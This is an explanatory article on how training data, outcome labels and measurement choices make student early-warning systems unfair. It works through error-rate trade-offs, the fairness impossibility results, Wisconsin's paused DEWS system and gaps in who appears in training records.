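# How training data and measurement choices make student early-warning systems unfair

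## What early-warning systems predict and from what records

An early-warning system is a rule or statistical model that uses student records to flag, or mark as at risk, students who seem likely to fail a course, drop out or graduate late. Schools and colleges use these systems because they have more struggling students than their staff can help, and because signs of trouble often appear in the records years before a student leaves. What happens after a student is flagged depends on the school. The U.S. Department of Education's *Issue Brief: Early Warning Systems* (2016) reports that, among American public high schools with a system in 2014–15, 85% responded to flags with a meeting of teachers and administrators and 83% with a meeting with parents. Fewer schools provided more expensive help, with 37% assigning an adult mentor and 30% a case manager.

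### Threshold rules and trained models

The simplest systems are threshold rules. Someone picks a few records and sets a limit on each, and the system flags every student who crosses any of them. The usual records are attendance, behaviour and course performance, which American educators call the ABCs. Much of the practice comes from research in Chicago and Philadelphia.

In 1999 the Consortium on Chicago School Research devised an "on-track" indicator for students finishing their first year of high school. *The On-Track Indicator as a Predictor of High School Graduation* (Allensworth and Easton, 2005) defines students as on track if they have earned at least five full-year credits and have no more than one semester F in a core subject (English, mathematics, science or social studies). Among students who entered Chicago high schools in 1999, 81% of those on track after a year graduated within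 four years, compared with 22% of those off track. The indicator also predicted graduation better than test scores did. In the class that entered in 2000, the graduation rate was 68% for on-track students from the bottom quarter on eighth-grade tests and 37% for off-track students from the top quarter.

In *Preventing Student Disengagement and Keeping Students on the Graduation Path*, Balfanz, Herzog and Mac Iver (2007) followed almost 13,000 Philadelphia sixth graders from 1996 to 2004 and looked for flags in the district's existing records that would identify future non-graduates. They wanted flags for which about 75% or more of the flagged students failed to graduate, and which identified about 10% or more of all non-graduates. Attending 80% of the time or less, failing mathematics, failing English and getting an out-of-school suspension each met both conditions. Only 71% of students with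 an unsatisfactory final behaviour mark failed to graduate, but they made up half of all non-graduates. Almost every suspended student also had an unsatisfactory mark, so the researchers replaced suspension with the behaviour mark as the fourth flag.

A trained model uses weights learned from past students' records instead of hand-set limits. An analyst supplies those records and each student's outcome, and software finds the weights for absences, failed courses and other factors that best reproduce the outcomes. Applying the weights to a current student's record gives a risk score, typically a number between 0 and 1. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes Wisconsin's statewide system, which used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores, family income, race and school size.

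A principal can read a threshold rule and argue with it, which is much harder to do with a model that has 40 weights. But a model can flag a student who comes close to several limits without crossing any of them. Faulty data can affect both kinds of system in similar ways. The Philadelphia researchers chose their flags by checking them against eight years of district records, so a systematic mistake in those records could have shaped the rule much as it would shape a model.

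### How many schools and colleges use them

The best national figure on how many American schools have early-warning systems is more than a decade old. The U.S. Department of Education surveyed a representative sample of 2,142 public high schools and found that 52% had one in 2014–15. The systems were more common in large schools than in small ones (58% versus 48%). The figures do not separate systems that use threshold rules from those that use trained models, and no later school survey seems to have done so either.

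Newer surveys cover related topics. In spring 2024 RAND, a research organisation, and the Center on Reinventing Public Education surveyed 190 school districts about absence. Early-warning systems were the most common approach the districts reported, according to the news site K-12 Dive, which gives no percentage. In June 2025 the National Center for Education Statistics found that 62% of public schools used a universal screening tool on student-level data to identify students at risk. Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025) reprints the result. A short reading test given to every child would also fit that wording, so the 62% is not an update of the 52%.

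The figures for colleges are more recent but less reliable. *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) reports that 72% of responding institutions used early-alert tools and 54% used predictive analytics to identify risk early. The gap probably exists because many alert tools only pass on a lecturer's concern. Of the 2,379 officers invited, 130 replied, which gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points, not counting any bias from differences between those who replied and those who did not.

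### One student's records

A hypothetical district has 2,000 ninth graders, half in group A and half in group B. The groups could be any two that a school records, such as students who do and do not qualify for free lunch. Ruth, in group B, has just moved to the district from another state.

Ruth's school record starts with an enrolment form. Her father writes her birth date, picks a home language and ticks a box for race. A district official chose the boxes years ago, and a clerk decides what to type when her father leaves one empty. Her eighth-grade marks stay blank until somebody requests them from her old school.

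Early-warning systems also use attendance registers. Teachers mark who is present, the front office decides which absences to excuse, and district policy determines whether a student who arrives at eleven counts as absent. A widely used measure is chronic absence, which means missing 10% or more of school days. Rates of chronic absence are comparable only if schools and districts record attendance in the same way. Diliberti, Chu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chronic Absenteeism Still a Struggle in 2024–2025* that districts probably defined attendance differently in the first two pandemic school years, and that some stopped reporting it at all.

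The gradebook records teachers' judgements of Ruth as well as facts about her. Her mathematics teacher fails her for the first semester because of missing homework, which another teacher might have accepted late. In Philadelphia, each classroom teacher also rated every student's behaviour as unsatisfactory, satisfactory or excellent, and this judgement became the most productive of the four flags.

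The last source is the learning platform, the software students use to read assignments and hand in work. It stores Ruth's logins and the time of each submission. The company that built it chose what counts as a login. College systems draw on such platforms, gradebooks, financial records and advising notes, according to the trade magazine Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*.

A predictor is a recorded fact that a model uses as input. The available predictors vary by school. The U.S. Department of Education found that over 90% of high schools with early-warning systems used attendance and course grades, but only 44% recorded homelessness (48% of high-poverty schools and 36% of low-poverty ones).

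To train a model, an analyst in Ruth's district builds a table from earlier cohorts, with a row for each student and a column for each predictor. The last column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. Ruth is not in this table because nobody knows her outcome yet. Her row has the same columns, but the label is blank. When she graduates or leaves, the analyst will fill it in and add her row to a later training table.

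The outcome label depends on researchers' choices as much as anything else in the table does. In the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems*, the bad outcome is dropping out or taking more than four years to graduate. The Philadelphia researchers allowed a fifth year, so they would count a student who finishes in five years as a graduate, while Wisconsin's label would count that student as a bad outcome. Researchers also treat transfers differently. Allensworth and Easton excluded students who moved out of the Chicago system from their graduation rates. Balfanz and colleagues counted such students as non-graduates, reasoning that many adolescents who transfer after trouble at school later drop out. Both choices are defensible, but excluding transfers omits students who left and failed to graduate, while counting them as non-graduates mislabels some who graduated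 elsewhere.

The district wants to know which students need help, but no file records this directly. Need for help is a construct, meaning a quantity that one cares about but cannot record directly. A recorded quantity used in place of a construct is a proxy. The label, on-time graduation, is a proxy for not needing help. Predictors can be proxies too. The construct in the Philadelphia study was disengagement from school, and the researchers used absences, behaviour marks and failed courses because districts collect those routinely and seldom measure how students feel or think about school.

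The fitted model gives Ruth a score of 0.35, an estimated 35% chance of not graduating on time. The district's tutoring programme has room for 500 students, so an administrator sets the cut-off at 0.30, which selects 500. Cut-offs often come from administrative constraints like this one. Chicago's five-credit cut-off came from the district's rule for promotion to tenth grade, although only 40% of students with exactly five credits graduated in four years, compared with more than 70% of those with six.

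Ruth's name goes on the list that her adviser opens on Monday. The adviser may call Ruth's home, or may know about the move and decide to wait. Either way, the adviser may write a note, which becomes a new record.

### Counting the errors

Four years later the district can compare its flags with what happened. "Graduates" here means students who graduated on time.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
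| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Did not graduate on time | 100 | 300 |
| Non-graduates flagged | 60 | 210 |
| Graduates flagged | 90 | 140 |
| Base rate | 10% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 90 of 900 = 10% | 140 of 700 = 20% |
| Miss rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 90 of 300 = 30% |
| False discovery rate | 90 of 150 = 60% | 140 of 350 = 40% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the bad outcome. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful students whom the system flagged. The miss rate is the share of students with the bad outcome whom the system did not flag. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged students who succeeded. Several published studies call predicted graduation the "positive" result, so their "false positive" is a student whom the system missed.

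Graduates from group B were twice as likely as graduates from group A to have been wrongly flagged. But 60% of the flagged students from A graduated, compared with 40% of those from B, so A has the higher false discovery rate. A also has the higher miss rate. Which of these differences matters most depends on what schools do with the flags. If flagged students get tutoring, the errors mainly harm the students who are missed, because they don't get that help. If teachers steer flagged students away from harder courses, the errors mainly harm those who are wrongly flagged.

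The rates pull apart because the base rates differ. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *f* for its false-alarm rate and *m* for its miss rate. Then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*].

The numerator is the share of the group that graduates but is flagged, and the denominator is the share that is flagged at all. If the district gave B the same false-alarm and miss rates as A, 10% and 40%, it would flag 70 of B's graduates and 180 of its non-graduates. B's false discovery rate would then be 28% against A's 60%, and the gap between the groups would grow from 20 points to 32. When base rates differ, equal false-alarm and miss rates always produce unequal false discovery rates, unless the system raises no false alarms or catches no non-graduates.

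The same formula shows the risk of applying one district's rule in another with a different graduation rate. Balfanz and colleagues report counts by number of flags for 12,037 Philadelphia sixth graders, 57% of whom did not graduate from the district. The four flags marked 5,772 students, of whom 29% graduated, and missed 40% of the non-graduates. The paper does not report the false-alarm rate, but its counts imply that about 32% of graduates were flagged. If flags had the same false-alarm and miss rates in a district where only 10% of students fail to graduate, 83% of the flagged students would graduate.

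Without the transfers, those counts give a miss rate of about 38% instead of 40% and a false discovery rate of about 31% instead of 29%. The difference is small for the whole cohort but would be larger for a group whose families move often.

Scores are calibrated by group when students with the same score have the same actual success rate whatever their group, so that a 0.35 means the same for Ruth as for a student in A. The flags in the table, treated as a score with two values, fail this test because flagged students graduated at 60% in A and 40% in B. A model that passes the test can still have very different false-alarm rates across groups. Suppose a different model gives every student either a high or a low score, and in both groups 55% of high scorers and 5% of low scorers fail to graduate on time. To match the base rates, 100 students in A and 500 in B must have the high score. If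 the district flags them all, 45 of A's 900 graduates (5%) and 225 of B's 700 (32%) get a false alarm.

### Five faults in the data

All of these rates, as well as calibration, depend on the recorded outcome, so they can look good even when the records are flawed. The records can be flawed in five ways, which call for different remedies.

A coverage gap is a difference between the students in the training records and the students on whom a school uses the system. For example, if few past students in the training table changed schools in ninth grade, as Ruth did, the model has little relevant data for predicting her outcome.

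The district may have chosen the wrong outcome to predict. A student who is miserable and barely passes for four years needs help, but is labeled a success if they graduate on time. The system can therefore direct help to the wrong students even when every record is accurate.

An early-warning system may target the right outcome but learn from records that misstate it. For example, a student who moves away and graduates elsewhere may still be recorded as a dropout. Such mistakes, called label error, distort both the model and any later check of the model against the same records.

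A predictor may be recorded inaccurately. If one school excuses absences after a phone call and another requires a doctor's note, the same absence can be recorded as excused at the first school and unexcused at the second. When the size or direction of such errors differs between groups of students, the problem is called differential measurement error.

Finally, earlier help may have changed the outcome. Suppose Ruth's adviser does call, a tutor gets her through mathematics, and she graduates on time. The next training table will then record a student with many absences, a failed course and a good outcome. The row is accurate, but a model trained on enough rows like it will give a lower risk score to the next student with the same record, who may then not get a call.

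## When a prediction is unfair: the Wisconsin case

Blaming the data for an unfair prediction first requires a definition of "unfair". That definition depends on whether a flag mostly brings students help or mostly lowers teachers' expectations of them, and each view supports a different complaint.

### The stigma argument and the support argument

The stigma argument is about students who would have graduated anyway:

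1. A flag leads teachers to expect less of a student, and students do worse when teachers expect less of them.
2. A student who would have graduated has little to gain from extra help, so nothing makes up for this cost.
3. Among such students, belonging to one group rather than another should not change the chance of bearing the cost.
4. The system flags a larger share of group B's graduates than of group A's.

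If all four premises are true, the system wrongs group B. The fourth is about false-alarm rates, and it holds in the hypothetical district, where the system flagged 20% of B's graduates and 10% of A's.

The evidence for the first premise consists mostly of warnings. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues, citing work from 1966, that "at-risk" labels have become self-fulfilling for marginalised students, particularly once educators start to see those students as at risk. In *Lost in Translation* (2022), which draws on interviews with experts, an assistant professor suggests that a teacher who sees only risk scores might give less time to a student predicted to fail than to others.

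The support argument starts from a different view of what flags do:

1. A flag brings help that the school cannot give to everybody.
2. The school should offer this help in order of risk.
3. The system flags B's students only when their risk is higher than that of the A students it flags.

Some students in B then go without help that students in A who are equally at risk receive. The third premise can be checked by comparing the graduation rates of students in each group who have the same score. The false discovery rate is a poor substitute because it averages over all flagged students. In the hypothetical district, 60% of B's flagged students failed to graduate, against 40% of A's. This could be because B's students had to be at higher risk to be flagged, or because the threshold was the same for both groups and B had more students far above it.

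A reasonable person could reject a premise of each argument. Critics of the stigma argument can say that nobody knows in ninth grade who will graduate, so a school has done all it can if it treats two students with the same risk alike. Its defenders can reply that B's graduates did nothing to earn their higher scores. The support argument rests on the questionable assumption that the students at highest risk would benefit most from help.

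People who study these systems tend to worry more about missed students than about false alarms. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems that schools buy from vendors, calls missing a student the more insidious error because advisers never notice that student. It says a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary intervention.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which studies risk scores for criminal defendants, provides a simple way to measure the harm behind the stigma complaint. If everyone above a cut-off gets the same extra penalty, the difference between two groups' average penalties is that penalty times the difference in their shares above the cut-off. In the hypothetical district, the average harm would therefore be greater for B's graduates than for A's by a tenth of the harm of one flag. If the flag is a benefit, B's graduates would instead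 receive a larger average benefit, by a tenth of the benefit of one flag. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to direct help, but she limits her analysis to penalties.

### Why no system passes every test

Her paper grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended, a high-risk score that was right equally often for both groups had to produce some imbalance in the error rates.

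The reason is a rearrangement of the formula for the false discovery rate. Write *d* for that rate and, as before, *p* for the base rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *m* for the miss rate. Then

*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × (1 − *m*).

Suppose the hypothetical district found a system with the same false discovery rate (50%) and the same miss rate (40%) in both groups. The false-alarm rate would be about 7% in A (1/9 × 1 × 0.6) and about 26% in B (3/7 × 1 × 0.6). Better data would close this gap only if they made the predictions perfect or changed the base rates.

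Wisconsin's base rates are further apart than that. WPR, the state's public radio network, reported that 95% of White students, 85% of Hispanic students and 72% of Black students graduated on time in 2023–24. A system with the same false discovery rate and miss rate for each group would flag Black graduates about seven times as often as White graduates, and Hispanic graduates more than three times as often.

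Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration by group, with each score also matching the actual risk. The second is that graduates have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-graduates do too.

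Call the graduates' average *x* and the non-graduates' average *y*. When scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, or *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*.

With A's base rate of 10%, this makes *x* one-ninth of 1 − *y*. With B's base rate of 30%, *x* has to be three-sevenths of 1 − *y*. Both can be true only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means that every graduate scores 0 and every non-graduate scores 1. So all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so a counsellor who rated every student by hand would face the same conflict.

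These theorems show only that a system must fail at least one test when base rates differ. A badly built system can fail more tests than it has to, so the theorems don't excuse every disparity, although people sometimes read them that way.

### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

Wisconsin's early-warning system, DEWS, began as a cheap substitute for more funding for struggling districts. *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), by the news site The Markup, recounts that the state's education department asked for $20 million in 2011 to send to these districts. The governor instead cut nearly $800 million from state school funding over two years. The department began piloting DEWS in 2012. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students, each marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk of not graduating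 on time.

The 40-odd predictors included attendance, state test scores, suspensions and changes of school. They also included gender, disability, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, and race, which Perdomo and colleagues list as seven categories. Others described the student's year group, such as the percentage who were not White. Educators could easily have missed that the system used race. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* mentions only "a combination of student demographic attributes". The Markup found that the department's guide for schools did not list race, gender or lunch status as inputs.

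Some students objected to the use of race regardless of the error rates. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, say they were shocked to learn that the state used race to predict their futures. Deleting the race column would still have left the system with much of the same information. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated that when Perdomo and colleagues trained a model to guess whether a student was White from school and district data alone, it was wrong only 17% of the time.

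The DEWS score was an estimated chance of graduating on time, from 0 to 100, so a low score meant high risk. The department set the cut-off at 78.5 and gave each score a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most students. A student was high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, which usually meant a score below about 75.5. A score above about 81.5 usually meant low risk, and anything between was moderate. About 11% of students got the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one.

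In the department's 2021 validation, 74% of the students whom DEWS predicted would not graduate on time did so, according to *False Alarm* (2023), the main article by Todd Feathers, the reporter who led the investigation. This false discovery rate is the most quoted fact about DEWS. Townsend and Newton's article incorrectly applies it to DEWS predictions in general, describing them as wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time. If the moderate group is left out, the figures in Perdomo and colleagues imply that DEWS was wrong about roughly one student in ten. Predicting that everybody would graduate on time would have been wrong about as often, so the overall error rate is not much use either.

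A cut-off of 78.5 also makes a high false discovery rate likely. A student with a score of 74 got a red mark even though the model estimated a 74% chance of graduating. Feathers explained in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023) that the department had accepted more false alarms to catch more of the students who would drop out. The labels did separate students by risk. Among the roughly 215,000 eighth graders Perdomo and colleagues followed, fewer than 70% of the high-risk group graduated on time, compared with about 90% of students statewide.

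### What the 42-point gap measures

*False Alarm* also reports the finding that contributed most to DEWS's reputation for unfairness. The department's own unpublished analysis found a "false alarm rate" that was 42 percentage points higher for Black students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students, than for White students. The article defines this rate as how often students graduated on time after DEWS predicted that they would not, which, taken literally, is a false discovery rate. The stigma argument depends on the false-alarm rate in its standard sense, which is the share of on-time graduates whom DEWS had predicted would not graduate on time.

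The literal reading is hard to believe. If the overall false discovery rate was 74% and Black students had the highest rate of any group, theirs was at least 74%, and well above that unless nearly all the flagged students were Black. If half of the flagged students were Black and half White, a 42-point gap would require rates of 95% for Black students and 53% for White students. But only 71% of all Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time in 2022, according to The Markup. Flagged Black students would have graduated far more often than Black students in general, which would mean DEWS was ranking them backwards. Perdomo and colleagues found that students of colour with higher scores graduated more often, and that the scores were closer to the truth for them than for White students.

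The figure does fit the other numbers if it is read as a gap in false-alarm rates. If 11% of students were high risk and 70% of those graduated, about 8.6% of all graduates had been marked high risk. Black students made up 9% of enrolment and, at a graduation rate of 75%, about 7.5% of graduates. A false-alarm rate of 47% for Black graduates and 5% for everyone else would give about that total. This rough calculation groups Hispanic and White students together, but the result is also in line with the sevenfold difference that unequal base rates alone would produce.

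So the department probably calculated the false-alarm rate, and the article probably explained it backwards. The arithmetic doesn't prove this, because the 74% and the 42 points might come from different cohorts or from different definitions of a predicted non-graduate. Only the department's counts for each group would show which rate it used. If it used the false-alarm rate, the fourth premise of the stigma argument was true in Wisconsin by a wide margin.

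### Who came first in the queue

If schools use low scores to direct support, the errors in DEWS also disadvantage students of colour. The scores underestimated nearly every student's chance of graduating on time, but they underestimated White students' chances the most. Among students who graduated on time at a rate of 80%, Perdomo and colleagues found that White students had scores of around 35, while students of colour had scores closer to 60. A White student with a score of 45 was therefore more likely to graduate on time than a student of colour with a score of 60.

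Both of those students would have had a red mark, but a counsellor who had time for 20 students and started from the lowest score would have reached the White student first. The same bias affected who got a red mark near the cut-off, because students of colour graduated less often than White students with the same score. Wisconsin's students of colour therefore had to be at higher risk to get the same priority, as the support argument's third premise requires.

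The system flagged too many students of colour and also put them too far down the list, but these findings concern different students. More students of colour had low scores, so more of their eventual graduates fell below the cut-off and were wrongly flagged. Those placed too far down the list really were in trouble, but their scores were too optimistic compared with those of White students. A study of Virginia's colleges also found that the direction of the bias depended on the measure.

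The comparison groups Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American students together, so it does not prove that Black students in particular lost priority. Perdomo and colleagues say it is unclear whether DEWS widened the gaps in graduation.

Unequal base rates do not make this second disparity unavoidable, since a model can be calibrated in two groups even when their base rates differ. When Perdomo and colleagues trained new models on the Wisconsin data, the scores were close to the actual graduation rates for students of colour and for low-income students. The state could have done the same. But if it had corrected the scores and kept the number of red marks fixed, some red marks would have moved from White students to students of colour. Many of those students would have graduated, so the gap in false-alarm rates would probably have grown. In Wisconsin, fixing the disparity behind the support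 argument would have worsened the one behind the stigma argument. Deciding which disparity to reduce requires knowing how a red mark affected students.

### What the high-risk label did

Perdomo and colleagues estimated this by comparing students within 1 point of the cut-off, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 got the high-risk label, while one at 78.6 got the moderate label. Such students are otherwise nearly alike, so the label probably caused any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

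| Students near the cut-off | Number | Estimated effect of the high-risk label on on-time graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Students of colour | 1,086 | +1.8 points | −7.0 to 10.7 |
| Eligible for free or reduced-price lunch | 1,476 | +2.8 points | −5.0 to 10.6 |
| Female | 782 | −0.1 points | −10 to 10 |

An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the interval runs from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect. The Markup, working from a draft, reported that DEWS had no effect on the graduation rates of high-risk students, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues still say that DEWS may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage.

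The estimate is also some evidence against the stigma argument. If red marks badly damaged students' prospects, students just below the cut-off should have graduated less often than those just above it. For students as a whole, a loss of more than about 2 points is unlikely given the data. For students of colour, the interval extends down to −7 points, so the evidence is weakest for the group that people who make the stigma argument want to protect. The comparison also cannot detect a harm that red and yellow marks both cause.

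Some harms would not appear in graduation rates. Townsend's counsellor declined to recommend her for advanced courses because her marks had slipped. She took them anyway, with Newton's encouragement, and enjoyed them. She attributed the counsellor's decision to her marks, not to a DEWS score, but a red DEWS label could prompt the same advice, and a student who followed it might still graduate on time. The students Feathers interviewed had not known that DEWS existed, so the label could have affected them only through adults. Feathers told PBS Wisconsin that the risk was greatest for new ninth graders, whom nobody in the building knows yet.

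It is also unclear whether red marks brought students much help. The department said that if a high-risk student had low attendance, the school could choose a research-based way to improve it. It advised schools to deal with high-risk students first and arranged some training. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never prescribed what schools should do about a score and never systematically recorded what they did. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. In Racine, middle schools used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A student who got a red mark for missing school could have been placed in this programme.

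Trials elsewhere give modest support to the idea that flagging students helps them get support. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 Midwestern schools, about half of which were randomly assigned to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but suspensions and low grade averages had not changed.

In reply to critics, the department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis was not racist. "It's math that reflects our systems," she wrote, adding that the education system is systemically racist, which is why the department needs tools like DEWS. After seeing the findings, she said that the reporters fundamentally misunderstood the system, but did not say how. She gave PBS Wisconsin a fuller answer, saying that the department should be concerned about how labels affect students, but that the label was meant to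 give them access to help. After ten years, the department had no records that could show that the help arrived. If it could show this, its defence would be good, because the false-alarm gap would then mostly mean that some Black and Hispanic students got tutoring they didn't need.

### Flagging schools instead of students

Some critics proposed helping students without labeling them individually. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the labels might violate civil rights if demonstrable benefits did not offset the stigma. He recommended using aggregate data wherever they would suffice (García Mathewson, 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*).

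Perdomo and colleagues argue that in Wisconsin they would. They trained two models on about 160,000 eighth graders and tested them on another 40,000. One model used everything available about each student and school. The other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes, so it gave the same score to all students with the same school and district data. The researchers took the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, to match the share that DEWS labelled high risk. Of the students the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model picked.

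The full model is better at finding future non-graduates, but the researchers argue that this hardly matters for deciding where to send help. Suppose help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points. This is possible for anyone whose chance is below 95%, and both groups are far below that. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so helping 11% of them, about 7,150 students, would produce about 360 extra graduates whichever model chose them.

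This conclusion assumes that the help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same 5 points. If it prevented one failure in ten, it would produce about 280 extra graduates in the group that the full model picked and about 230 in the school-level group. There is no good evidence on which assumption is closer to the truth, because the 5-point estimate comes only from students near the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the school-level group might respond better to the help, since its students had higher attendance and test scores and so needed to improve less to graduate.

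School-level targeting can also miss students who need help, because a struggling student in a successful district gets the same low-risk score as everyone else there. About 10% of students in the test data had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not in the school-level model's high-risk group. The researchers reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them. That may be true on average, but a student whose counsellor relied on the list could still be overlooked. The school-level model also takes race into account, because its inputs include the racial make-up of year groups and districts.

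The case for directing help to whole schools is strongest where schools are as segregated as Wisconsin's. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its students who leave without a diploma, and over two-thirds of the students in those five are Black or Hispanic. Funding smaller classes there would reach many of the students DEWS was meant to identify, without giving anyone a colour-coded risk label. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in similar Midwestern states but warn against assuming that it holds in places like New York City.

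The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction announced in a letter to districts that it was pausing DEWS and a companion system for college and career readiness. It removed the data from school dashboards on 12 October 2023 and told districts to use local data in the meantime. In August 2026, the department still said on its page that it was evaluating the future of both systems.

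## Students who are missing or thinly recorded in enrolment data

After Wisconsin paused DEWS, its districts fell back on local data, which cover far fewer students than the state's records and may include almost nothing on a student who has just arrived. Both are coverage gaps, meaning that the training records don't match the students a school wants to score.

Training records can have four kinds of coverage gap. They may leave some students out. They may include too few members of a group for a model to learn how predictors relate to outcomes in that group. They may hold only a short history for some students, as with Ruth, whose eighth-grade marks are still at her old school. Or they may come from another institution or an earlier period, with different students or rules.

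Having too few minority students in the data is only part of the problem, though discussions of fairness often reduce it to that. The usual remedy is to add more of these students or give more weight to those already there. When Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) tried this on records from Virginia's community colleges in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, it barely helped, whereas short student histories mattered a good deal.

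### Students who never enter the training table

Researchers leave some students out deliberately. Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, built dropout models for four American universities from the records of first-time, first-year students in bachelor's programmes. Those records don't include students who transfer in for the third year. In Virginia, Bird and colleagues left out high-school students taking college courses, as well as courses without letter grades, most of which were remedial. A college could still run either model on the excluded kinds of student, and it would get a score for each of them with no sign that the score was an extrapolation.

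Other students are missing because the college asked for permission to use their data and did not get it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, emailed 4,000 University of Michigan students to ask whether they would, hypothetically, let the university use their data for learning analytics, a field that includes early-warning systems. Only 272 answered. The response rate was 40% below the overall rate among Black students and 31% above it among White students. Among those who answered, the share who agreed did not differ significantly between ethnic groups.

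The effect on a training table depends on how a college treats the students who never reply. The study's counts allow a rough comparison:

| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 1,108 | 684 |
| Agreed | 71 | 17 |
| Refused | 27 | 11 |
| Share in the training table if silence means no | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Share in the training table if silence means yes | 97.6% | 98.4% |

If the college includes only students who explicitly consent, White students are about two and a half times as likely as Black students to be in the data, and few students from either group are included. If it includes everyone who does not object, almost nobody is missing. The counts are small, and students might answer a real request differently, but the default seems to affect who is missing far more than refusals do. This is easy to miss in the University of Michigan School of Information's article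 about the study, which quotes Florian Schaub, one of the researchers, on differences in "opt-out preference rates". Schaub thinks students should still have a choice, and that institutions should carefully adjust their models to account for it.

Black students who took a follow-up survey reported less trust in the university, which may help explain the missing replies, although the researchers could not survey people who never replied. Reluctance also extends beyond one group. In *A decade later*, 369 people watched videos of three kinds of learning-analytics system. They viewed the predictive kind least favourably and were generally unwilling to share much personal data.

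### Models from other colleges and other years

A college with too little data of its own can use a model trained on another institution's data. Gardner and colleagues tested this with models that predicted whether a first-year student would return the following autumn. They ran each university's model on data from the other three, and also averaged the predictions of the three outside models. They measured performance by the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen student who returned has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who left. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

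Every borrowed model did about as well as the local one at two of the universities, while results at the other two were mixed. The averaged models matched the local model at all four, and borrowing did not measurably widen AUC differences between groups defined by sex and minority status.

This is encouraging, but the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. One of the universities kept 57% of its first-year students, while the other three kept 80%, 94% and 98%. An average of models from those three could rank the first university's students correctly and still give nearly all of them scores that were much too high. This would not affect a counsellor who worked up from the lowest score, but a college that flagged everyone below a fixed score would miss many students who were about to leave.

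Gardner and colleagues summarise an earlier test in which a model trained at a liberal arts college missed 15% of at-risk students there. At four partner institutions, it missed between 16% and 39%, with an average of 25%.

Even two courses at the same college can differ enough that a predictor that works in one is unreliable in the other. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) concludes that the predictive value of online activity depends strongly on course design, incentives and base rates. Starting an assignment early might distinguish keen students in one course but mean very little in another where the lecturer gives marks for it.

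A college that trains a model on its own past students has a similar problem if its students or rules have since changed. Some of this is unavoidable because the outcomes used as labels can take years to observe. Virginia's degree model predicts completion within six years, so it was trained on students who first enrolled between 2007 and 2012, although the researchers wanted it to work for students enrolled in 2019. A college fitting the same model at the end of 2026 could not use anyone who entered after 2020, so its newest training students would have spent their first year in the pandemic.

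The pandemic also changed which predictors colleges have. Many stopped requiring admission tests when test sites closed, as *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (2023) recounts. At Middlebury College, where the tests are optional, about 26% of the 256 students who signed up for the experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) had no score on file. The researchers had to estimate their scores from other facts. A model trained on earlier cohorts, in which nearly everyone had a score, would have learned little about students without one.

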